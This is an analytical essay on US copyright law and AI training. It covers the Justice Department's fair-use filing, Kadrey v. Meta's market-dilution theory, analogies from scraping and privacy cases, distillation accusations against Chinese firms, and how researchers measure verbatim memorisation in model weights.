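On 1 September 2026, the US government filed a statement in In re OpenAI, the combined New York lawsuits in which The New York Times, other publishers and book authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, this appears to be the first time the federal government has intervened directly in a case about AI training. The statement does not bind Judge Sidney Stein.

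The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training a language model on written works is fair use. It also argues that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, subsidise "old mainstream media companies" and help foreign competitors. It says the Copyright Office's contrary view of market harm deserves no deference, so two parts of the federal government now publicly disagree about market harm.

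The Department used the writer Joan Didion as its example instead of Alsup's schoolchildren. As a teenager, Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The Department argued that, under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

Didion is a better comparison than the schoolchildren in that she made copies, but the example doesn't address Chhabria's objection. He was worried about a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. Didion could only write at a human pace, so his reasoning gives no ground for holding her liable. The Department's more serious reply is that books which merely share a genre with the original do not cause the kind of harm that copyright recognises, however many there are.

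As Sag noted soon after the filing, the Department reached its conclusion by separating training from a model's later outputs. It argued that possible harm from those outputs is "simply not relevant" to whether training is fair. Yet it also counted the stories, songs and film scripts that people can write with a model as benefits of training. A court that counts those benefits should also count the harms from the same outputs.

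The Department strictly separates training from output. That position is also hard to reconcile with the Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS four weeks later, though the ruling does not bind Judge Stein.

### The pending cases

In *In re OpenAI*, the Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce parts of its articles. The *Bartz* plaintiffs never made that claim about Claude. The Department wants Stein to treat any such output as a separate matter, and the Copyright Alliance has filed a brief on the other side. The lawsuits were still pending in November 2026.

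Concord v. Anthropic, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics, raises the same problem in California. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) gave a hearing date of 15 July, but the hearing did not take place then. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, lists it for 21 October.

Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). It stresses that the lyrics were among billions of other copyrighted works. The publishers replied in August that this point defeats Anthropic's defence, because a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no justification for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's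 own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

If Judge Eumi Lee asks whether Anthropic needed a very large collection, as Judge Alsup did, the publishers' argument will probably fail. If she asks whether it needed these songs, as the Third Circuit asked about the headnotes ROSS used, Anthropic will have to either admit that it could have done without them or say that lyrics are especially useful, which suggests that it wanted their expression.

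At the October hearing, Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and could not get a clear account of the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs in a separate suit against Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Lee had not yet ruled by then on whether training Claude on the lyrics was fair use.

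## Can the volume of copying or of output make training unlawful under copyright?

The scale of AI training can mean how many works a developer copies or how much competing work people then produce with its model. A developer could copy seven million books to build a spam filter that competes with none of them, or train a model on a few hundred romance novels and sell thousands of new ones. US courts have dealt with large-scale copying since the age of the photocopier. Large-scale competing output is a newer issue, and *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in a copyright journal, notes that Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about it.

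### One scientist's photocopies

In 1985 a group of scientific publishers sued the oil company Texaco over photocopies of journal articles. Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists. To avoid searching everyone's files, the two sides agreed to try the case on the files of one scientist chosen at random, the chemical engineer Donald Chickering. The trial covered eight complete articles he had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Chickering never used five of them, according to Ster's *Photocopying and Fair Use*.

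The Second Circuit at first treated American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994) as a case about only eight articles copied by Chickering, a Texaco scientist. In July 1995 it amended its opinion to treat his copies as representative of the practice of all Texaco's scientists, and confined its ruling to "institutional, systematic, archival multiplication of copies". The judges did not decide whether a professor or an independent scientist copying for his own research would infringe, but said that such a person might well not. Patry (1995), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, welcomed the change. He had represented the publishers early in the case and thought it unrealistic to litigate every researcher's files separately.

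So eight photocopies that might be lawful in a professor's files might be unlawful as a sample of a company's routine copying. Texaco also copied to develop products for sale, and the court did not say how much weight it gave to that purpose or to the scale of the copying. But it did object that systematic copying supplied more scientists with articles while Texaco avoided paying for licences or more subscriptions.

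AI developers also copy systematically, and far more than Texaco did. But Texaco's copies served the same purpose as the journal, whereas Alsup and Chhabria both thought that training had a different purpose. Once they had reached that view, the volume of copying hardly counted against the developer. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued it. In his June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Chhabria held that copying whole books was reasonable, because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. He also followed *Connectix* in treating the number of copies as unimportant.

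When a court assesses market harm, it considers what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A small developer that trains on one publisher's novels therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that its own model has sold little.

### Can an owner count fees that nobody has paid?

The publishers in *Texaco* could not show they had lost many subscriptions. Scientists wanted single articles, and the court thought Texaco would have bought only a few more subscriptions if it had stopped copying. The publishers won on market harm because they had lost licence fees. Since 1977 a non-profit body, the Copyright Clearance Center, had sold permission to photocopy, article by article or for a fixed annual fee. By the end of 1989 it had taken in about $27 million.

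Texaco replied that this reasoning was circular. The publishers had lost a fee only if Texaco needed their permission, and Texaco needed permission only if its copying was not fair use, which was the question the court had to decide.

Judge Jon Newman, writing for the majority, gave two answers. He counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets", so an owner could not invent a market for the sake of the lawsuit. He also thought it sensible to treat copying as less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it. He wrote that the reasoning would be circular only if the availability of payment settled the case by itself.

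Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought the market would never develop unless courts first rejected Texaco's defence. According to Ster, he noted that the Center's licences covered only 30% of the journals Texaco subscribed to. He said checking each article would require "that an intellectual property lawyer be posted at each copy machine". He gave little weight to the annual licences large companies had bought, because their only alternative had been to risk a lawsuit. He also noted that the *Journal of Catalysis* charged institutions twice what it charged individuals, and inferred that its publisher already expected the institutions' scientists to make copies.

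Patry thought Newman had answered the objection on the facts of the case but warned against turning the answer into a general rule. An owner may stay out of a licensing scheme because it prefers to negotiate with each user, and that choice should not make copying its work fairer.

Newman's answer limits the circularity but does not remove it. If cautious companies pay because they fear lawsuits, their payments help prove that a market exists, and the market then counts against companies that did not pay. AI developers face the same problem, because every training licence one of them buys gives authors evidence against the rest.

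Courts have since added that lost fees for a transformative use do not count as market harm. The Second Circuit reasoned this way about search in *HathiTrust*, and Chhabria applied the same principle to Meta. The two sides disputed whether a market for licensing books to AI developers existed or soon would, but he held that it made no difference, because authors are not entitled to monopolise that market. He noted that the owner in every fair use case has lost the fee for the disputed use.

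This avoids the circularity but makes the purpose of the copying decisive. Lost training fees don't count if training is transformative, but they do if it is more like Texaco's archive. The decisions are therefore more consistent than they look, because Judge Bibas, who counted a potential market for training data against ROSS, had already found that ROSS's use was not transformative.

### What happened in Kadrey v. Meta

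About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages. Meta also wanted books, because they are long, consistent and usually well written. In October 2022, while trying to license some, it downloaded the shadow library Library Genesis to test whether such books were useful, planning to buy licences if they were. In spring 2023, after staff escalated the matter to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated files instead. It then confirmed that Library Genesis held most of the books that certain publishers could license, and ended the negotiations.

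The thirteen authors argued that Meta had harmed them because Llama could reproduce their text and because they had lost licence fees. But Meta had trained its models not to reproduce the text, and neither side's expert could extract more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed for the purpose. Chhabria compared this with *Google Books*, where searchers could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book and the authors still lost. He rejected the licence-fee argument for the reason above.

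Chhabria thought a third argument, which the authors had barely made, could have won. This argument, market dilution, is that people can use a language model to write books quickly and cheaply, and that those books compete with the ones it was trained on even if they copy nothing. He reasoned that "indirect substitution is still substitution", as when somebody buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one.

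Dilution would affect some authors more than others. Chhabria doubted that it would cost Agatha Christie many readers, but thought it might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its market, while less famous biographies of Johnson might not. He expected news articles and gardening guides to be more vulnerable than most novels, because readers want them mainly for information.

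### A worked example of dilution

In a hypothetical genre, readers buy 100,000 books a year, spread over 1,000 titles by human authors. Then people use a language model to publish 9,000 new titles, none of which copies a sentence or a character from any existing book. Total sales stay the same, but the new titles account for 30% of them. The human authors now sell 70,000 books, or an average of 70 per title instead of 100.

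Suppose also that if the developer had trained its model only on licensed books and books out of copyright, the machine-written titles would have been worse and would have taken 12% of sales. A court could then measure the loss in three ways:

| What the court counts | Lost sales |
|---|---|
| Only sales lost to copies or near-copies | 0 |
| All sales lost to machine-written titles | 30,000 |
| Only the sales that training on copyrighted books added | 18,000 |

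The authors have no case under the top row, which is market substitution in the narrow sense. The bottom row is closest to Chhabria's theory, because he compared the present market with one in which language models exist but are not trained on copyrighted books.

The example also shows why dilution is easy to miss. An average machine-written title sells between three and four copies, so no human author loses much to any one of them. Chhabria explained that courts had not needed the idea of dilution before because they had usually compared one original with one later work, and a single competitor that isn't a copy seldom does much damage.

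Some titles could lose far more than the average. If the 100 best-known titles had half the sales and kept all of them, sales of the other 900 would fall from 50,000 to 20,000, a loss of 60%. But cheap new books might also attract new readers. If total sales rose to 130,000 and the machine-written titles took the same 30% share, the human authors would sell 91,000 books, only 9,000 fewer than before. Market share alone therefore does not show how many sales anyone has lost.

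### The missing evidence

Chhabria listed what the thirteen authors had failed to show:

- whether Llama could write whole books of this kind, or soon would be able to;
- what the machine-written books on sale were, and whether they competed with, say, Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence;
- how many sales the competition cost, and whether the loss was likely to grow;
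- how much of the threat came from training on copyrighted books.

The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. One of their experts briefly cited articles about machine-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible short-term effect on sales of the authors' books.

The authors lost for lack of evidence even though Meta had the burden of proving fair use. Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not ruled out future harm. But once Meta had offered some evidence that its copying did no damage, the authors needed evidence that it did, and they had only speculation. They relied on Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024), in which the Second Circuit had inferred harm without sales figures. Chhabria distinguished that case because the Internet Archive let people download the publishers' own books for free.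 To infer harm from Llama, he would have had to assume that people would use it to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of these authors' books, and that copyrighted training data had made the competing books meaningfully better.

Chhabria conceded that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". The ruling bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action, and it left open their separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) reads the order as strongly implying that dilution might receive more serious consideration with better evidence. Chhabria expected plaintiffs with a better record to win often, but he thought non-profit training in fields such as medical research might be fair even if it caused some dilution.

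### Should lawful competition count as harm?

Judge Alsup thought that it should not, and compared the new books to the work of schoolchildren who had been taught to write well. Meta and Matthew Sag likewise argue that, in legal terms, a model's output can harm an author's market only if the output itself infringes. None of the 9,000 titles in the example infringes, and any of them would be lawful if a person had written it.

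Meta also cited *Sega*, in which Judge Reinhardt refused to protect Sega from Accolade's competing games. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games had not benefited from the creative expression in Sega's code. Llama writes better because it learned from well-written books, so he did not consider its competition legitimate in the same sense. This difference is real, but it depends on his view, which Sag disputes, that word choice and word order remain expression even when software records them as statistics.

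Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* criticizes the Copyright Office for adopting a similar theory. It argues that the theory confuses training with output, has no relevant precedent, and is speculative because it assumes that people who love Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels will accept any other romance as a substitute.

The last objection is a good reason to demand evidence, and it is one reason the authors lost to Meta, but it does not justify ignoring the evidence if an author has it. The lack of precedent is also less damaging than it sounds, because no earlier copier had made a tool that could write millions of competing works. The objection about training and output has the same answer as the Justice Department's objection. A court that counts the benefits of a model's output, as Chhabria did for Meta, should also count the harms.

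A more serious worry is that dilution would protect things that copyright deliberately leaves free, such as the romance genre or a spare prose style. Liang and Lu (2026) summarise both sides of this dispute in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*. Critics of the present law argue that buyers often pay for an artist's style, so a model that imitates it can displace the artist without infringing copyright. Defenders reply that exclusive rights over style would be hard to define and would give a few people control over large areas of creative work.

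The dilution theory is narrower than a right over style because it does not forbid anyone to write anything. It matters only when somebody has copied protected books and needs a legal excuse for doing so. If a publisher hired a thousand ghostwriters who had bought their own books, and they produced the same 9,000 titles, competing authors would lose the same 30,000 sales and have no claim. Still, the theory would in practice let authors charge for competition that would otherwise be free, which is a reason to count only the losses that the copying caused.

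### Which sales did the copying cost?

In the invented example, the copying caused 18,000 lost sales, but that figure comes from comparing a model trained on all the copyrighted books with one trained on none. If the developer had left out only one novel, the model would have written almost as well, and that novel's author would have lost almost as many sales.

Liang and Lu model this problem mathematically, although they use the model to propose a new definition of infringement rather than to measure market harm. Under their definition, an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. They treat each work as a point in space and a generator as a rule that turns a set of points into a larger set. In one version, the generator can produce anything between existing works.

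In a simple case, ten works sit at the points 1 to 10 on a line, and the generator can produce anything from 1 to 10. Removing the work at 5 makes no difference, because the works at 4 and 6 still surround the gap, but without the work at 10 the generator cannot produce anything above 9. Whichever single work is removed, the generator can still produce anything from 2 to 9. Outputs outside that range depend on the work at 1 or the work at 10.

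Liang and Lu then consider what happens as the collection grows. If very unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of outputs that depend on any single work falls towards zero. If highly original works are more common than that, some outputs may always depend on one of them. The analysis is theoretical, and they do not measure which case describes real novels or pictures.

If their first case is right, copying more books weakens each author's claim. A developer with seven million books could truthfully tell every author that the model would write just as well without hers. If a court accepted that answer each time, no author would have a claim, even though the developer could not have built the model without the books as a whole. Because courts consider widespread copying, they have a reason to compare the model with one trained on no unlicensed books, as Chhabria did. But that comparison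 makes it harder to say how much of the loss a particular author suffered.

There is more evidence that people are publishing machine-written books than that those books have displaced human ones. Liang and Lu report that a surge of machine-written books led Amazon's Kindle store to limit how many books people could self-publish each week. That shows an increase in titles, but titles that nobody buys don't take sales from other books. They may still make other books harder to find. Meta's finding of no effect is also limited, because it covered a short period after the release of one model, and readers of a Pulitzer Prize winner may be the last to switch to machine-written books.

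A more convincing study would follow the sales of individual titles in one genre over several years, identify the machine-written ones, and find out which models produced them. It would also estimate how well those models would write if trained without copyrighted books. Retailers hold most of the sales figures, and only the developers could easily retrain their models without those books, so an author would probably have to sue to get much of this evidence.

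## Where else does the law treat an act differently once it is done by machine at scale?

Trade secret and privacy law have faced a problem similar to the one that divides copyright judges over AI training. Anyone may ask a website for an insurance quote or notice a neighbour driving past. When a machine collects 43 million quotes or records a driver's every journey for a month, US courts have sometimes, but not always, treated the act differently.

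### Forty-three million insurance quotes

Compulife sells a database of life insurance prices to insurance agents. It builds the database from insurers' rate tables, using a method only insiders know, and encrypts the copies it sends to customers. It also runs a free website where anyone can enter an age, a sex and a few other details and get quotes. At the time of the dispute, the site did not limit how many quotes a visitor could request.

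David Rutstein ran websites that competed with Compulife, and his group hired a hacker to scrape Compulife's site. Her program requested quotes for every combination of personal details in two zip codes, one in New York and one in Florida, and saved more than 43 million quotes in four days. The same job would have taken people thousands of hours. Rutstein had separately got into the database by misleading Compulife into thinking he worked for a licensed customer.

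Compulife sued over the scraping of its quote database, alleging misappropriation of trade secrets, which are valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The trial judge rejected the scraping claim because every quote was available to the public. On appeal, in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit held that public availability did not settle the claim. The database could be a secret even though no single quote was, and taking enough quotes would at some point amount to taking the database. Newsom wrote that Compulife had implicitly let the world see "as many quotes as is humanly possible", but that a robot could collect more. He compared the scraping to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont methanol plant. The court in that case held that they had used improper means to discover DuPont's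 process, even though they broke no aviation rule.

Newsom left the trial court to determine whether the hacker had taken enough and whether her method was improper, so he decided less than this language suggests. After a second trial, Compulife won $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. Judge Andrew Brasher upheld the award in the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024).

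Brasher was more cautious about automation. He wrote that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the internet depends on it. He considered this scraping deceptive because the defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to get answers from its server. This reasoning is not very convincing, since any program that queries a server has to use a format the server accepts. Rutstein's lie about working for a customer was plainly deceptive, but it gave him a different route into the database.

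The damage to Compulife's business supports the ruling better. Nobody knew what share of the database the hacker had taken, and the trial judge could only estimate the number of quotes at between 3 million and 43.5 million. Brasher accepted that this was enough because Compulife's revenue had fallen while its quotes kept appearing on the defendants' sites. In effect, he judged the size of the taking by the competitive threat it created.

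According to Crouch (2024), the defendants asked the Supreme Court whether an act that is lawful "when performed manually by a human" becomes unlawful when a robot does it. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, as WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) reports. Compulife's other claims failed. Florida's anti-hacking statute covers only computers behind a technological barrier, and Compulife had not shown that there was one. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that copyright did not protect the arrangement of the code behind Compulife's online form.

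### Public facts about private people

The Supreme Court had already considered the difference between scattered facts and a compilation in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989). A CBS journalist asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people. Much of the information in them, such as arrests and convictions, was public somewhere.

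The Court held that the FBI could refuse. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of records scattered among courthouses and police stations, and that a single computerised summary would destroy that obscurity. The ruling concerned an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, so it did not stop the journalist from visiting the courthouses and compiling the same list by hand.

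The Court next applied similar reasoning to police tracking. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. In 1983 the Court had held that using a radio beeper to follow a car on one journey was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. In United States v. Jones (2012), police attached a satellite tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed it for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of data.

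The majority in *Jones* ruled against the government because officers had physically attached the device to private property. Five justices also indicated, in two separate opinions, that tracking someone for this long would invade privacy even if officers never touched the car. Justice Samuel Alito observed that a month of constant surveillance once required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Police could justify using those resources only in exceptional cases, so most people had not needed legal protection from it.

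In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court based a holding on that reasoning. The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, 12,898 location points in all. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It said that people do not give up all constitutional protection "by venturing into the public sphere" (Root, 2026, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*).

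A threshold of seven days suggested that the amount of data mattered. In Chatrie v. United States in June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to a much shorter period. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of it, and eventually received about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie. The government argued that this was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed because "even short-term monitoring" can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations. Justice Elena Kagan added that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies", according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

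Alito dissented, partly because the period was so short. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reports that Kagan treated the case as an easy extension of *Carpenter*, while the law firm alert *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) calls it a significant one. Either way, police can no longer avoid the Fourth Amendment just by asking for less location data. The Court now gives more weight to what the records can reveal than to how many there are.

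### When cost does the work of a rule

Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) explains why a change in technology can matter even when the law stays the same. One of his examples is a court file containing someone's social security number and bank details. Anyone could read the file, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the right boxes and searching thousands of pages, so few people did. Once courts put searchable records online, a stranger could find the same details in seconds.

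Surden calls this kind of obstacle a latent structural constraint. It results from the technology of the time, whereas a fence is built to keep people out. It can still protect people as well as a law would, and sometimes better, because a large enough obstacle prevents an act that a law can only threaten to punish.

Suppose people do something whenever the benefit exceeds c + p × s, where c is the effort and expense of the act, s is the penalty and p is the chance of incurring it. If no law forbids the act, p × s is zero and only c discourages anyone. When a machine reduces c to almost nothing, the people whom c protected lose that protection, just as they would if legislators repealed a statute that protected them.

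Compulife's website fits this account. At $10 an hour, 2,000 hours of copying by hand would have cost $20,000, while a $1,200 annual licence would have supplied the whole database. Nobody had a good reason to copy it by hand, so Compulife could leave the site open at little risk.

When an obstacle disappears, Surden advises policymakers to identify the harm it prevented and regulate only that, rather than always replacing the obstacle with a law. Obstacles prevent useful acts as well as harmful ones. In 2021 a New York engineer used a bot to gather Covid vaccine appointments from several public booking systems and publish them in one place, which few people would want to forbid. Ford (2016), in *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy*, similarly argues that good privacy rules make an invader's burdens and benefits match those of society. A warrant does roughly this, because the police have to justify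 a search to a judge even when the search itself is easy.

Authors could make the same argument about AI training. Nobody could read GPT-4's training data in a lifetime, so lawmakers never had to decide whether anyone should be free to learn from that much text. Perhaps they left learning unrestricted only because they assumed the learners would be people.

That is a good reason to reconsider the rule, but it does not prove that authors have lost a right. Most people want to keep their bank details from strangers, whereas copyright deliberately leaves ideas and styles free to use. It is hard to show that anyone relied on slow reading to protect novelists. Novelists may have relied more on slow writing, because a rival needed months to produce a competing novel. Chhabria's theory of market dilution concerns the loss of that protection.

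### Machines that may keep collecting

Courts have been more tolerant of scraping when websites sue under anti-hacking law. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, notes that *Compulife* was the first federal appeals decision in more than five years to expand liability for scraping. The two rulings before it had narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute.

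One of those rulings was hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn. hiQ automatically collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which employees were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, at a preliminary stage of the case. It reasoned that visiting a page open to everyone probably does not count as accessing a computer "without authorization", even if the visit is automated. It also worried that companies such as LinkedIn could create "information monopolies" if they alone decided who could collect data their members had made public.

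Surden's argument exposes a weakness in that reasoning. An employee who updates a public profile expects some people to see it, but probably does not expect software to monitor every change and alert their employer. Monitoring every employee this way by hand would have been expensive for any employer. The Ninth Circuit gave the members' privacy little weight because they had chosen to make their profiles public, but *Reporters Committee* shows that public facts can still deserve some protection from being compiled.

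hiQ eventually lost on other grounds. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, including through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping.

Meta and X, formerly Twitter, later sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools. Meta sued over the collection of public pages from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 Judge Chen ruled for Bright Data because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping by someone who was not logged in. Judge Alsup dismissed X's similar complaint in May 2024. He held that X could not use state law to create a private copyright system over posts whose copyright belongs to users. He also found that X had not plausibly alleged damage to its servers.

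These rulings matter to AI developers because scraping supplies much of their training data, as Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. But the rulings mostly decide what a website's owner can forbid. An author whose novel appears on a public page keeps her copyright, and a developer that copies the page still needs a defence to a claim of infringement.

### Learning from another company's model

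AI companies have recently made their own complaints about automated collection. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a "widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. But in the same February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

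In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The alleged campaign involved about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026).

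In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge in a joint cybersecurity advisory, which named six Chinese companies, including these four, and described resellers that hid where the questions came from. The advisory adds official weight, but it is not a court's finding, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

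If the June figures are right, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily ask Claude that many questions. As in *Compulife*, no single exchange would look improper, and the complaint depends on adding them together.

A trade secret claim would still be harder to prove than Compulife's. Compulife's quotes came from a secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it. Claude's answers are not drawn from a database in this way, and collecting 28.8 million of them does not give anyone its weights. The accused companies could also argue that they had only studied a product by using it. The Eleventh Circuit noted in 2020 that the federal trade secrets statute expressly permits reverse engineering, a defence that Rutstein's group never raised. Copyright would not help much either, because US law requires a human author.

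The alleged fake accounts are a bigger problem for the accused companies. Trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and hiQ's contractors got hiQ into trouble in a similar way. *hiQ* and the *Bright Data* cases would offer little protection because they concerned pages that anyone could open without logging in. A company that collected the same answers through honest accounts, under terms that allowed it, would be in a much stronger position. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they lawfully sell AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba and two other Chinese companies, 蕃新聞 reports, citing the Financial Times.

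Anthropic's complaint about distillation is in tension with its defence of training on books. It told Alsup that a model may learn from works without their authors' consent, as long as it gives users no infringing copies. A company that distils Claude can say the same about Claude's answers. Anthropic can reply that it objects to fraud and broken contracts, not to learning. That reply is consistent, but it is weakest when applied to the millions of books Anthropic took from shadow libraries. Anthropic also cannot easily object to the number of questions asked, or to the competing product that results, without helping authors who make the same arguments about their books.

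### The machine or the damage?

Changing one fact at a time helps separate automation from its effects. If Rutstein had hired a thousand clerks to copy the quotes by hand, they could have finished in a few hours each, and Compulife would have lost the same customers. Newsom's remark about what is "humanly possible" might excuse the clerks, but they would have taken just as much of the database. If an economist had instead used the hacker's program to study insurance prices and published only averages, the automated copying would have been the same, but Compulife would probably have lost no sales and would have a much weaker case under Brasher's reasoning.

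The rap sheets also suggest that the harm matters more than whether a machine is involved. The FBI began collecting them in the 1920s, long before it had computers, and a paper file could have exposed Medico's past just as thoroughly. Computers made such files easier to compile and search, which made exposure more likely.

Automation can still matter when the dispute is about permission. A business that opens a free website to customers may reasonably expect people to use it at a human pace, and a bot can exceed that permission before it does any damage. This argument does not apply well to books, because publishing a novel invites people to read it but does not permit anyone to copy it, by hand or by machine.

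Courts also require an injury that the law recognises. Compulife had a secret database and Chatrie had an interest in the privacy of his movements, whereas X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users. Authors own their books, so they start from a stronger position than X. But when a model produces new books that copy nothing, authors must still persuade a court that losing readers to those books is a legal injury. The trade secret and privacy cases cannot settle this question, because trade secret and privacy law do not protect anyone from ordinary competition.

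A rule based on volume alone would also leave developers unsure how much they could copy. Newsom said only that taking enough quotes must "at some point" amount to taking the database, and Brasher never gave a number. In *Carpenter*, the Court held that seven days were enough, and eight years later it held that two hours were enough. Developers have to decide how many novels to copy before training begins, when nobody can yet count the sales authors will lose because of the finished model.

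## Does liability depend on what a model stores or produces?

A developer that deletes its training files still has the model's weights. If the weights contain a novel, the developer may make another copy of the novel each time it copies the model, even if no user sees a line of it. If the weights don't contain the novel, its author must base a claim on the copying done to train the model or on the text the model produces. In November 2025, an English court and a German court reached opposite conclusions on whether a model was a copy of works used to train it. US courts have not yet had to decide that question.

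### How numbers can hold a novel

A language model stores weights that make some next tokens more probable than others, not a file for each book. After most openings, many continuations are plausible. But Lemley and Cooper show in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that after "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) gives a very high probability to the next few letters of the first Harry Potter book. If the same happens at every later step, software that always picks the most probable token will write out the rest of the book.

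Researchers say a model has memorised training text when it retains the text closely enough for someone to reproduce it from the weights. Nobody can identify which weights hold the opening of *Harry Potter*. According to Lemley and Cooper, even a model's developers usually can't say what it has retained, or where.

A model cannot retain everything it is trained on. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that his company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That averages one or two bytes per image, far too little to store them all. But training may preserve a few works in detail and almost nothing of the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how much of any one image the model retains. Works that appear many times in the training data are more likely to survive, and larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones.

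### Measuring memorisation

To test for memorisation, researchers give a model the opening of a passage and compute the probability that it will continue word for word. They multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens:

p = P(first token | opening) × P(second token | opening and first token) × … and so on to the end.

Suppose the continuation is 50 tokens long, or about 38 words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of producing the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is about once in 194 attempts. At 99% per token, the probability rises to 61%. At 50% per token, the model would need more than a quadrillion attempts on average.

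Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the opening and the next 50 as the target, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a trillionth of that threshold.

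Shorter passages are less reliable evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. The model correctly completed about 7.5% of 10-token endings from articles in its training data. It completed endings from comparable articles it had never processed about a quarter as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable writing.

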